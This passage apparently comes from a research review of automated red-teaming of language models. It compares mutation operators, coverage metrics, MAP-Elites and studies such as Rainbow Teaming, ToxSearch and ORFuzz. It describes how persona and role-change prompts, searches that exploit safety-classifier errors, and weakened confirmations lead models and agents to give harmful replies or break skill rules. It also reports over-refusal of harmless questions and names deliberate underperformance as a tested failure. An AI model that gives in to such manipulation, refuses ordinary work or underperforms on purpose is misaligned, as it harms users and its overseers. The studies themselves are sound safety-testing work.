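Much of the apparent disadvantage of rewriting in ToxSearch came from invalid outputs, and the number of these depends on the generator. A safety-trained model may refuse to write a provocative prompt but agree to replace one word in it. In the EvoTox experiments by Corbo and colleagues, the uncensored generator also raised toxicity faster than the others. ToxSearch also requires every offspring to be a question, which puts rewrites at a further disadvantage because they can easily turn a question into a request, while a word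 swap rarely does.

The conditional rates roughly estimate the results without invalid outputs. Informed rewriting would lead by even more, at 15%. Paraphrase would still trail antonyms, but the gap would be smaller, at 5.1% against 6.8% rather than 3.0% against 6.3%. This assumes that the missing offspring would have done as well as the valid ones. They might have done better, because a generator is most likely to refuse the most provocative rewrites.

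Neither ToxSearch nor the study of fifteen models used current frontier models. Zhang and colleagues' generators included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have overtaken. A model that follows instructions more reliably might make large changes without losing the useful parts of a prompt, which would weaken the link between large steps and rare improvements. It might also refuse more often in red teaming. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), a later study from the ToxSearch team, keeps the same operators and uses less compressed copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, but it investigates how to group prompts and run the search in parallel.

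Researchers could settle the question by running two sets of searches with the same current generator, the same seeds and the same number of tests on the target model. One set would accept only steps measured as small, and the other only steps measured as large. The searches would need separate populations. In ToxSearch all the operators share one, so an antonym swap may reach the elite because of a parent that a rewrite produced.

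## How much of the space of prompts does a set of operators reach?

An operator that often produces prompts better than their parents can still leave whole subjects unexplored. Suppose we are searching for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. If the search starts with questions about tides and keeps finding good ones, it may never produce any about bread.

### What is possible and what is likely

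Synonym swaps can reach only the texts their word lists allow, and a program can count them all. An operator that uses a language model has hardly any such limit, because the model samples its replies and almost every text has some tiny chance of appearing. It is more useful to ask what a run is likely to produce within its evaluation budget. If one offspring in 10,000 is a question about bread, a run that tests 2,000 offspring has only an 18% chance of producing at least one.

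Selection narrows this further. Suppose half the population consists of questions about tides, which score 0.6, and the other half of questions about bread, which score 0.5. A text's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, as in the film example. For simplicity, assume that offspring replace their parents and keep their topic and score. The ratio of tide questions to bread questions then grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per generation and reaches about 38 to 1 after 20 generations. In a population of ten, the bread questions have probably disappeared by then, even if one a few mutations away would have scored 0.9.

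In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) compared search methods on small neural networks by counting how many combinations of two network properties each method reached. An evolutionary algorithm that selected only for fitness reached fewer than random sampling did with the same number of evaluations. Mouret and Clune suggest that the algorithm used too many evaluations on offspring of the best networks it had found. They describe the paper as a preliminary draft, and their experiment used networks rather than prompts, but a search over prompts can also concentrate on a few successful lineages.

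### Measures that can disagree

Researchers measure coverage by dividing texts into categories and calculating the share of categories that contain at least one text. For example, questions sorted by three topics and three question words (who, when and where) fall into a grid of nine categories, or cells. Another measure, the QD-score (for "quality-diversity"), adds up the fitness of the best text in each filled cell.

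Coverage and QD-score can rank runs in opposite orders. A run that fills all nine cells with questions scoring 0.3 has 100% coverage and a QD-score of 2.7, while a run that fills four cells with questions scoring 0.9 has 44% coverage and a QD-score of 3.6.

Other measures, such as the average dissimilarity over all pairs of texts or the number of topics, need no grid. In the invented example below, two questions on the same topic have a dissimilarity of 0.05 and two on different topics have 0.45.

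| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about tides | 5 | 8 |
| Questions about bread | 5 | 1 |
| Questions about chess | 0 | 1 |
| Number of topics | 2 | 3 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Run B reaches more topics, but its average is lower because 28 of its 45 pairs share a topic, compared with 20 in run A. A tester looking for subjects that cause errors would prefer run B. Someone collecting training data might prefer run A because it has several examples of each of its topics.

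Many red-teaming studies measure diversity by word overlap, often with Self-BLEU, which rises as texts share more words and short phrases. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that word overlap and embedding distance can both miss differences in the method of attack or the type of harm. They instead use a grid of risk categories and attack styles, and report 27.63% better coverage and a 25.97% better QD-score than earlier methods. But their results provide little evidence about mutation or crossover, because they train models to write prompts rather than evolving the prompts.

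Coverage of a grid depends on how the designer divides it. Splitting one length range into ten adds cells without changing any of the texts. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty because no candidate can have that combination of features or because the search has failed to find one, and they define coverage as a share of the fillable cells only. In the 216-cell grid described earlier, Mitra found that the search stopped filling new cells after about 20 generations, which either reason could explain.

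### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced, uses the grid during the search as well as for measuring the result. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses features, such as topic and question word, and divides them into categories or ranges. The resulting grid is called the archive.
2. The search generates some random candidates and measures their fitness and features. It puts each candidate in the matching cell and keeps only the best one per cell.
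3. It picks a filled cell at random and applies mutation or crossover to the candidate there.
4. It measures the offspring's fitness and features to find out which cell it belongs in.
5. If that cell is empty or holds a worse candidate, the offspring takes the place. Otherwise the search discards it and returns to step 3.

The archive is now the population. A bread question scoring 0.5 competes only with other bread questions, so a tide question scoring 0.6 cannot displace it, and selection no longer favours one region of the prompt space over another.

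In the experiment with neural networks, Mouret and Clune ran MAP-Elites and three other methods 20 times each. MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and found the best single network, even though one of the other methods selected only for fitness. Most networks in the final archive had parents in nearby cells, but their longer lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. A mediocre network in one region could therefore be an ancestor of a good one elsewhere.

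When the algorithm mutates a neural network, it cannot choose the cell in which the offspring will land. Mouret and Clune remark that if it could choose, nobody would need MAP-Elites, because a program could work through the cells one at a time. With text, the designer can target a cell by prompting the generator for, say, a question about bread.

### Naming the destination

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, build that request into the mutation operator. Their archive for safety testing has ten risk categories and ten attack styles, such as role play and slang, which gives 100 cells. Each iteration has five steps:

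1. The search draws a parent at random from the archive.
2. It chooses a destination cell, with a strong preference for cells where the current prompt is weak.
3. The generator rewrites the parent twice, first to match the destination's risk category and then to match its attack style.
4. A filter discards the offspring if its wording is too close to the parent's. This removes about 24% of them.
5. The target model answers the offspring, and a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

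In a harmless version, the parent might be "When is high tide?" and the destination might be a "who" question about food. The first rewrite could change the topic, giving "When did shops first sell sliced bread?", and the second could change the question word, giving "Who first sold sliced bread?"

The search strongly favours weak cells as destinations. A cell's chance of selection is proportional to e^(−F/t), where F is the fitness of its current prompt and t is 0.1. A cell with a fitness of 0.2 is about 1,100 (e^7) times as likely to be selected as one with a fitness of 0.9. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, but according to the accompanying text, the search favours low fitness.)

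The operator thus steers coverage by naming a particular cell in every instruction. Without this, a generator may keep returning to the same subjects. The disadvantage is that the search files each offspring under the cell in the instruction without checking whether it belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this design partly because a classifier could also put prompts in the wrong cell. But generators sometimes fail to follow instructions, as the synonym operator in ToxSearch did, so a full grid may contain prompts that match their labels poorly.

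One of the study's two evaluators partly checks whether prompts fit their cells, because it counts a success only if the target's answer is harmful in the way the cell's risk category specifies. About 95% of the final prompts for one Llama 2 model passed. The study has no similar check for whether prompts match their attack styles.

### What the archive adds to the instruction

If an instruction can name any cell, the generator could write a new prompt for each cell without a parent. Samvelyan and colleagues compared this approach with mutating a parent in a search for trivia questions. The grid had 10 topics, 4 question words and 10 length ranges. A question succeeded if a judge preferred a larger model's answer to the target model's.

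| | Parents from the archive | New question each time |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 97% | 90% |
| Mean fitness | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Naming the cell alone gave 90% coverage, and using parents from the archive added 7 percentage points. Coverage understates the archive's benefit because it also counts cells holding unsuccessful questions. These had a fitness of 0.1, compared with 1 for successful questions. Judging by the mean fitness, about 90% of cells held a successful question with the archive and about 77% without it.

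Most of the gaps left by the second approach were for short questions. The operator's instructions can specify a topic or a question word exactly, but they specify length only as longer or shorter. Repeatedly shortening an existing question may therefore reach a narrow length range that a single attempt misses. If so, parents are most useful for features that the designer can't specify precisely.

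In the safety experiments, the full method had a higher success rate than writing new prompts. It also beat a version in which offspring could compete only for their parent's cell. Prompts that worked in one category were apparently useful starting points for the search in others.

Too much of this reuse makes the prompts less diverse. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that compares offspring with parents, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had begun to fill many cells with nearly the same effective prompt, which is possible because one prompt can fit several categories. A count of filled cells would not reveal this, so a study that reports coverage also needs to measure how much the texts differ.

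High coverage also took many tests. A safety run had 2,000 iterations and handled at least 16 prompts at a time, or at least 32,000 candidates for 100 cells. Even after the filter, more than 200 tests per cell remained. A search limited to 2,000 tests would have only 20 per cell on the same grid.

### More prompts in the same cells

Rainbow Teaming can return at most one prompt per cell, even if it finds dozens of good ones. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit. Its generator writes 20 variants per iteration, and the archive keeps every prompt for which a judge puts the probability of an unsafe reply above 0.6. The judge scores each reply separately, so the search does not have to compare each new prompt with all the others in its cell.

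After 1,000 iterations against one model, RainbowPlus had collected 10,418 different prompts on average, while Rainbow Teaming had 100, the size of the grid. Both methods had a diversity score of 0.84, calculated as 1 minus Self-BLEU. Because the calculation is slow, Dang and colleagues used only one prompt per cell, so the score doesn't measure how varied the 10,418 prompts are. As the paper describes it, the similarity filter works on the variants from a single iteration, so near-copies from different iterations could build up.

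With the best prompt from each cell, RainbowPlus also succeeded more often, 66% to 97% of the time depending on the target model and the seeds, compared with 3% to 64% for Rainbow Teaming. However, Samvelyan and colleagues had reported more than 90% for Rainbow Teaming on the models they tested, using a generator with 70 billion parameters and 2,000 iterations. Dang and colleagues ran their comparison with a 3-billion-parameter generator and 1,000 iterations. The smaller generator may have weakened the baseline, though the target models also differed.

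Selecting prompts by score is another reason for caution. Dang and colleagues select prompts with a small version of the Llama Guard safety classifier and evaluate them with a larger version. In earlier work, Samvelyan and colleagues tested selection by Llama Guard's score instead of by comparison. Success rates rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, which suggests that the search partly exploited the classifier's mistakes.

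Storing more prompts per cell shows more ways a model can fail within a category, but it adds no categories. Both teams list the fixed, hand-written grid as a limitation. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) adds invented personas to RainbowPlus's mutation instructions, partly to get variation that the grid doesn't cover.

### Groups instead of a grid

A search can also protect variety without predefined categories by sorting the population into groups of similar texts, called species, and using these groups when choosing parents. Shelar and Desell measured similarity by embeddings or by entailment and formed groups in two ways. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a group if it is close enough to the group's best member. Under the chain rule, the grouping through similar neighbours described earlier, it can join by being close to another member.

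These choices give four configurations, and ToxSearch without groups is the fifth. Shelar and Desell ran each configuration ten times from the same 50 seeds, stopping each run after 2,000 evaluations. Fitness was a harmfulness score from OpenAI's moderation tool, reduced by 15% if the target refused. The table gives medians over the ten runs. The last column is the largest group's share of all prompts that belonged to a group.

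| Configuration | Mean fitness of the top 50 prompts | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader rule | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embeddings, chain rule | 0.80 | 55 | 21% |
| Entailment, leader rule | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Entailment, chain rule | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| No groups | 0.60 | – | – |

The chain rule looks better, but ten runs are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for its advantage over the leader rule runs from −0.113 to 0.215 with embeddings and from −0.004 to 0.315 with entailment. The two rules also differ in which prompts may become parents, so even a clear difference would not show that the grouping caused it.

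The number of groups did not predict quality or variety well. The configuration with a median of two groups tied for the highest fitness, and configurations with more groups did not consistently have more varied top prompts. The average dissimilarity of the top 50 prompts fell during the search in every configuration, and neither rule reliably slowed the decline. Some decline is expected, because a lineage that finds a high-scoring prompt tends to produce more of them.

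The configurations differed more clearly in the topics of their best prompts. The search using embeddings and the chain rule had the same median fitness as the one using entailment and the chain rule, but they found very different sets of weaknesses. In the top fitness band, from 0.9 to 1.0, the embedding search had 21 groups with 20 different topic labels, while the entailment search had 70 ungrouped prompts from only seven topics, with 34 of them associated with a single seed.

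The counts of 21 and 70 are not directly comparable, because a group counts once however many near-copies it contains, while each ungrouped prompt counts separately. The figures also appear to combine all ten runs, since a typical run with embeddings and the chain rule had only three groups with a prompt scoring 0.8 or more. If so, each run contributed an average of about two groups to the top band.

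Shelar and Desell assigned each prompt a topic label by tracing its ancestry and finding the most similar seed, and they checked doubtful cases by hand. They warn that the labels are not a complete list of possible topics. Because the labels come from the seeds, they can show how many of the original subjects survived selection, but they are a weak test of whether the operators reached subjects that no seed contained.

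### Mutation with and without a corpus

A search can reach distant subjects without a mutation if it keeps drawing new seeds from a large collection. Pai, Shah and Patel (2026), in *NAAMSE*, test AI agents with a collection of more than 128,000 adversarial prompts, sorted into clusters by embedding. Each prompt gets a score from 0 to 100 for the severity of the failure it causes, and the score determines the next step:

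- Below 50, the search jumps to a different cluster.
- From 50 to just under 80, it looks for similar prompts.
- From 80 to just under 100, it mutates the prompt.
- At 100, it treats the area as exhausted and jumps to a different cluster.

Pai and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions over ten iterations:

| Search | Mean score | Highest score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
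| Collection and mutation | 79.76 | 100 | 100 |
| Mutation only | 54.79 | 80.42 | 20.14 |
| Collection only | 42.86 | 100 | 5.00 |

Mutation alone stalled, with six of its ten scores close to 53. Sampling from the collection found a prompt with the maximum score at the sixth iteration but could not refine it, and its last two scores were 5 or less. The full system reached the maximum three times.

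This pattern makes sense, but it rests on one starting prompt, one random seed and 30 scores in total. The mutation-only run also began at 47, while the other two began at 80. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target, the generator and the judge. The mean score penalizes exploration, because a search that visits unfamiliar clusters will often find nothing there. Pai and colleagues did not count the clusters each version reached, so the experiment supports combining the two sources of prompts but does not measure their coverage.

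### Finding out why a cell is empty

Pai and colleagues acknowledge that the seeds and operators limit what their system can cover. New seeds help when the designer knows which subjects are missing, while more varied operators may also reach subjects that nobody has listed. However, GPTFuzzer's templates rarely led to a new kind of attack, which suggests that free rewriting alone does not guarantee this.

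A designer can find out why a particular cell is empty by trying to write a text for it. Suppose the trivia search has no short food question beginning with "who". "Who created Caesar salad?" would fit, so the cell can be filled. The designer can then add this question to the seeds and look at its offspring, using code to check their length and first word.

If many offspring stay in the cell and some score higher, the operators work well there and the search had not reached it. More seeds, or instructions that name the cell, should help. If the generator lengthens the question every time, the new seed will fill the cell but the search can't improve on it, so the designer needs an operator that can keep a question short.

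## Do different operators find different weaknesses?

Each operator changes a different feature of the text, so we might expect each to expose a different kind of fault. Suppose a cooking assistant has a standing instruction to answer in English, and the seed is "Can I freeze cooked rice?"

| Change | Possible offspring | What a wrong answer might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Character edit | Can I freze cookd rice? | The model handles unfamiliar tokens badly |
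| Word swap | Can I freeze boiled rice? | The answer depends on a particular word |
| Paraphrase | Is it all right to put leftover rice in the freezer? | The model answers the same question inconsistently |
| Change of role or context | I'm a chef writing a menu in French. Can I freeze cooked rice? | The model lets the user's situation override its standing instruction |

Character edits can also expose weak keyword filters, programs that block messages containing listed words and may miss a misspelled one.

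However, the operator's name is not enough to identify the cause of a failure. If the assistant gets only the paraphrase wrong, the word "leftover" may be the cause. A tester can check by asking "Can I freeze leftover rice?" If the assistant gets that wrong too, a word swap could have found the same fault.

Most studies count how many failures an operator causes without sorting them by type. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a language model to remove content from texts or add to them, and compares the two edits. After verification, removal had an average success rate of 4.63% and addition 2.76%. Addition helped more for sorting software issues than for film reviews or news. Such figures can show which edit causes more errors, but not whether the two edits expose different weaknesses.

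### Operators designed for particular rules

An agent skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a job such as managing documents. Many skills include safety rules in plain language, such as asking the user before deleting anything. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, searched for ordinary requests that lead an agent to break these rules. They grouped their 16 operators by the kind of rule each one tests:

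| Family | Operators | What changes | Rule under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation weakening | 6 | How clearly the user agrees | What counts as a yes |
| Precondition skipping | 5 | The circumstances the user describes, such as urgency | Steps the agent must take first |
| Action reframing | 2 | The description of the action | Limits on a named action |
| Resource redirection | 3 | A destination or an amount | Limits on addresses, files or numbers |

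For a library skill that must get a clear yes before cancelling a reservation, a confirmation operator could make the user's reply lukewarm.

The system records the agent's actions as a graph and translates each rule into a forbidden path, such as one from a user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. A program checks the graph for these paths, but it relies on a language model to label the events first. The system runs each request three times and merges the records. This catches behaviour that appears in only one run, but the merged graph could also contain a path that no single run followed.

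The search found violations in 120 of 402 skills (29.9%). Li and colleagues do not report how many each operator family found, so the grouping describes only what the operators were designed to test.

One experiment tested parts of the system on 50 skills. The full search found violations in 17 of them. Choosing goals and operators at random reduced this to 11, and withholding the results of earlier attempts reduced it to 12. Replacing the operators with a fixed library of paraphrase templates had the largest effect, reducing it to 8. This fits the idea that paraphrase misses faults that more specific operators find. But the templates also replaced the language model that wrote the requests, so the requests may have been worse worded as well as less targeted. No version of the experiment removed just one family of operators.

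The causes of the violations don't match the four families closely either. Li and colleagues describe six recurring defects:

- rules written for a person at a keyboard
- rules that protect some risky operations but not others
- undefined terms
- references to missing tools
- warnings placed too late in the instructions
- rules that contradict each other

The confirmation operators are well suited to finding undefined terms, since a skill may never define what counts as confirmation. A plain request can reveal several of the other defects. In one home-automation skill, the confirmation step failed silently because the agent had no keyboard input. An ordinary request revealed this failure, so almost any operator that left the request intact could have found it.

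### Refusing harmless questions

Red teaming usually looks for replies that a model should have refused to give. *ORFUZZ* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the opposite fault, in which a model refuses a harmless question for safety reasons. Six of its ten operators make general changes, such as shortening a question or translating a few of its words. Two introduce alarming words, for instance by changing "end a Python process" to "kill a Python process", which is a normal phrase for stopping a program. The last two change the scenario or the task.

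The fitness function has to reward refusals without rewarding harmful questions, which a model should refuse. It is

r = (p_refusal − p_harmful + 1) / 2,

where p_refusal is the estimated probability of a safety-related refusal and p_harmful is the estimated probability that the question is harmful. A question with values of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9. If both values are 0.9, the model has probably refused correctly, and the score is only 0.5.

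ORFuzz also rewrites its operators during the search. A reasoning model looks for faults in an operator's instruction and writes alternatives. The system tries the original and the alternatives on the same seeds, keeps the instruction with the best average reward, and gives the results to the reasoning model for the next round.

Zhang and colleagues generated 450 questions for each of five models. On average, 6.98% of them caused an unjustified refusal, compared with 3.16% when the operators' instructions stayed fixed and 5.11% when operators were chosen at random. The paper's text gives 3.82% for the fixed version, but that is the drop from 6.98% to 3.16%.

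All these versions reached all eight of the study's safety categories, so better operators produced more failures but not in more categories. The seeds may explain this, since the system sorts them into the same eight categories before the search begins. There are no separate results for the ten operators, and such results would be hard to interpret because an operator's instruction may change a good deal during a run.

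A user study that the team ran before building ORFuzz gives a better hint that different changes expose different faults. Twenty people judged the replies of the same five models to several sets of questions. One set put a harmful sentence inside a harmless task, such as counting its words. Depending on the model, 27% to 87% of these questions led to an unjustified refusal. In a set of harmless questions written to resemble unsafe ones, the range was 0% to 17%. The models apparently had more trouble separating a task from the text it was about than handling a question that looked unsafe. However, the second set contributed only about 25 questions, and the two sets also differed in other ways that could have affected the results.

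The target model also affects which failures appear. Gemma 2 was more likely to refuse harmless questions about physical and mental health, while Llama 3.1 was more likely to refuse those about crime. A tester who ran the search on only one of them could mistakenly attribute that model's pattern of refusals to the operators.

### Changing who asks

PersonaTeaming gives the generator a character to write as. Deng and colleagues compared nine conditions. One was RainbowPlus without personas. Four added a fixed persona, either an expert with a motive for testing the model or an ordinary user with a detailed everyday life. Two had the generator create personas to suit each prompt, and the last two used generated personas without RainbowPlus's mutation instructions.

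All conditions drew on the same selection of up to 150 seeds. The table gives averages over six target models for the seven conditions that kept RainbowPlus's instructions. Diversity is again 1 minus Self-BLEU.

| Persona | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| First fixed expert | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Second fixed expert | 21.0% | 0.553 |
| First fixed user | 14.3% | 0.565 |
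| Second fixed user | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the success rate, while user personas mainly made the prompts more varied. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes prompts more effective and that details of everyday life make them more diverse. But an expert's motive can also make the request more harmful. ToxSearch's operator for adding harmful themes has the same problem.

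To see whether personas led to different attacks, the researchers compared the words that distinguished successful prompts from unsuccessful ones. Without personas, many of these words referred to history. With personas, more of them referred to stories and persuasion. But differences in the prompts' wording don't show that the model failed in different ways. For example, a stay-at-home parent persona will lead to prompts about home life whether or not those prompts expose a new weakness.

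GPT-4o was the generator and judge in every condition and also one of the six targets. Keeping the generator and judge fixed makes the conditions easier to compare, but any blind spot in GPT-4o's judgment affects all of them.

The choice of persona also matters when people write the prompts. In a separate study with 11 practitioners, participants were more willing to explore sensitive subjects when writing about an invented person than about themselves. One said that writing "I" felt "too close".

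### Trying the prompts on other models

If a search has found a weakness that many models share, its prompts should also work on models not used in the search. Shelar and Desell tested this with 437 different elite prompts from their ten ToxSearch runs, all evolved on Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each prompt once to six other models and scored the replies for toxicity.

| Model | Mean toxicity | Refusals |
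|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 43.9% |

The means are 30% to 54% lower than on the source model. (The paper labels both Llama 3.2 results as 1B, but its discussion makes clear that the lower one belongs to the 3B model.)

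Shelar and Desell's figures contradict their conclusion that transfer was strongest within the Llama family. The two Llama models average 0.176, while the other four average 0.207. The 3B model had the lowest mean, and the 1B model came third among the six. The paper's abstract is closer to the data in describing the small Llama models as the most resistant.

The conclusion may need to be narrower, because the Llama models may share a weakness with the source model that their refusals often hide. If every refusal had a toxicity score of 0, the other replies would average about 0.28 for the 3B Llama model and 0.26 for the 1B model, higher than for any of the other four models. If refusals scored 0.05, both averages would be about 0.24, the same as Qwen's. Separate toxicity scores for refusals and other replies would show whether the weakness is shared.

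The drop of 30% to 54% probably overstates how specific the prompts are to the source model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt's score on that model comes from a single reply, which the search kept because it scored high. Retesting the prompts on that model would probably give a lower and fairer baseline.

The paper also suggests that some operators work on most models while others work only on particular ones. The transfer results don't support this because they aren't broken down by operator. Such a breakdown would be a useful test. If prompts made by word swaps lost most of their effect on other models while paraphrased prompts kept theirs, the word swaps would probably be exploiting quirks of the source model.

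### What changes along with the operator

Two red-teaming systems with different operators usually differ in their seeds, generator, judge and budget too. Any of these can change which weaknesses appear in the results.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how large these effects can be. It describes a system that looks for six categories of failure, including disclosure of private data and deliberate underperformance. The researchers ran the system on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and removed one part of the system at a time.

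| Version | Confirmed failures | Categories reached |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47 | 6 |
| No requirement to cover the categories | 44 | 2 |
| Judge without comparison of meaning | 42 | 5 |
| No evolutionary mutation | 35 | 5 |
| No generation instructions for each category | 31 | 6 |
| No seed collection | 28 | 4 |

Removing the seed collection reduced the number of failures and categories found more than removing all the mutation operators together. Dropping the coverage requirement hardly changed the number of failures but confined them to two categories. The judge also mattered, because failures it does not detect are not counted. So if two studies with different operators report different weaknesses, the operators may explain little of the difference. Wei and colleagues used four kinds of mutation, which change words, syntax, context or attack strength, but they did not remove these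 one at a time.

Seeds and operators can also be confounded within a single system. For example, *AdversaBench* (2026) chooses operators based on the seed's category, so the number of failures per operator depends partly on which seeds each operator received.

A useful operator can look useless if the generator fails to carry out its changes. In a neighbouring field, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) mutates a formal description of a cryptographic data format to test whether software accepts malformed data. The study chose operators uniformly at random and counted the distinct types of violation each one triggered. One operator triggered three types despite appearing in only 169 mutants, while three operators that changed constraints triggered none, although each appeared in 191 to 235 mutants. The researchers attribute this to the language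 model, which often failed to carry out the changed constraints, so the weaknesses those operators were meant to find may still exist.

A study's categories of failure may also come directly from its operators. Only a study with a typing-error operator can report a weakness to typing errors. One operator in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* changes which group of people a request mentions, so it is well suited to finding refusals that depend on the group. If a study labels each failure with the name of the operator that found it, the operators will appear to find different weaknesses even if all the failures have the same cause.

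### Removing one family at a time

An experiment could separate the effect of the operators from these other influences as follows:

1. Fix the seeds, generator, target model, judge, selection rule and number of tests.
2. Sort the operators into families, such as character edits, word swaps, paraphrases, changes of role or context, and crossover.
3. Run the search with all the families, then once more without each family in turn. Repeat every version several times.
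4. Have people label the failures without knowing which operators produced them, using categories that do not come from the list of operators.
5. For each family, count the types of failure that appear when the family is present and never when it is absent.

When a family of operators is removed, the total number of tests has to stay the same, so each remaining family gets more. A type of failure then counts as specific to the removed family only if the others can't find it even with the extra tests.

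Repetition matters because a search can miss a type of failure by chance. If the other families find a certain type in half of all runs, there is a 12.5% chance that three runs will all miss it. The experimenter would then wrongly credit that type to the omitted family. With ten runs, the chance is about 0.1%.

Removing one operator family at a time can also mislead when families overlap. If paraphrases and role changes can both reveal a fault, removing either one will make no difference, but removing both would. Running each family on its own would reveal the overlap. Recording every operator in a failure's lineage would also help, because the failure may depend on earlier edits as well as the last one.

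Nobody appears to have fully tested whether different operators find different weaknesses. GPTFuzzer ran its operators one at a time, and TurboFuzzLLM removed one of its operators, but both counted the requests that a model answered without sorting the failures by type.

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests AI agents for cases in which the stored memory is correct but the agent uses it wrongly. Three of its six operator families change the question by rephrasing it, asking about something else in the memory, or asking about something the memory does not contain. For example, one rephrasing shortens "Based on the information stored earlier, where does Emma live?" to "Where does Emma live?" The other three leave the question alone and change the memory by updating a fact, deleting one, or altering something unrelated.

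The table gives the average number of distinct failures over three runs on one set of conversations. Every search had the same seeds and 8,000 tests.

| Memory system | Question changes only | Memory changes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 57.0 | 48.3 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 39.7 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 41.3 | 27.3 | 53.7 |

Using both memory changes and question changes found more failures than spending the whole budget on either kind. When only one kind was used, memory changes did better on Graphiti, which stores facts as a graph, and question changes did better on the other three systems. Meng and colleagues also found fewer failures when they removed any one of the six families.

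This is good evidence that the families complement one another in this setting, but the definitions of failure guarantee part of the result. For example, one type of failure occurs when an outdated fact ranks above its replacement, so a search that never updates a fact cannot produce it, however many questions it tries. The system also checks failures automatically against a rule for each operator. Meng and colleagues do not count the failures that only one family could find. Their results show that more kinds of change led to more failures, but not whether two kinds sometimes reveal the same underlying fault.

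*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* includes the hand-checking that this experiment lacks. It applied seven operators to 97 requests that a model should refuse and tested the 1,836 resulting prompts on two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but seemed to comply with the altered version. People then checked whether each altered prompt kept the original intent and whether the model had really complied. Only 19 of the 312 cases (6.1%) passed both checks.

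The 19 cases came from five of the seven operators. Averaged over all seven, that is fewer than three cases each, far too few to match operators with types of failure, and the researchers do not rank the operators. They also generated the prompts without feedback from the target models, so the experiment tests single mutations, not an evolutionary search.

The low confirmation rate would complicate the removal experiment. With five families and ten runs of each version, the experiment would need 60 searches. If each search produced 100 apparent failures, people would have to check 6,000. At a confirmation rate of 6.1%, about 366 would be real, or six per search. The experiment would probably need more candidates per search, or an automatic judge accurate enough to remove most of the false ones before people check them.

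## Can the search learn which operator to use?

An operator can be useful at the start of a search and nearly useless by the end. *GAAPO* (2025) tracks how this happens in a prompt optimiser with several operators. Diagnosing a prompt's errors and then rewriting it gave large gains in the first generations, but these soon faded. Adding worked examples could still improve a good prompt late in the run. As the parents get better, improving on them gets harder with every operator, but some operators lose their effect sooner than others.

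A search therefore has to keep trying its operators, and every trial uses part of the evaluation budget. Learning which operator to use helps only if the later gains outweigh the evaluations used on poor operators.

### Fixed shares, schedules and bandits

The simplest approach is to fix each operator's share in advance. Promptbreeder evolves its mutation instructions but picks among its nine operators with equal probability. GAAPO assigns 40% of offspring to random mutations, 20% each to error diagnosis and to continuing a list of good prompts, and 10% each to worked examples and crossover. The paper describes GAAPO as reallocating effort during the run, but the experiments use these fixed shares, which were not optimized. *SEE* (2024) instead uses different operators in different phases of the search.

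Other systems treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler who doesn't know the machines' payouts has to divide a limited number of coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. Here the machines are operators and the coins are tests.

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest bandit rule. With probability ε it picks an operator uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the best record. Because the random picks are uniform, a hopeless operator gets as many of them, on average, as a promising one.

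Thompson sampling takes uncertainty into account. It models the success rate of an operator with s successes and f failures as a probability distribution, Beta(s + 1, f + 1). It draws one number from each operator's distribution and uses the operator with the highest draw. Suppose operator A has succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and operator B in 1 of 2. B's draw will be higher about 38% of the time, because two trials are little evidence of B's success rate. If B then fails eight more times, the chance falls to about 1%.

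### What should count as a success?

The search also needs a rule for rewarding operators. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (Ashizawa, Hirose et al., 2025) uses a reward of 1 if the offspring scores higher than all its parents and 0 otherwise, which ignores the size of the gain. Suppose operator A improves on its parent by 0.01 half the time, and operator B improves on its parent by 0.10 a fifth of the time. The 0-or-1 reward favours A, although B gains 0.02 per offspring on average and A only 0.005.

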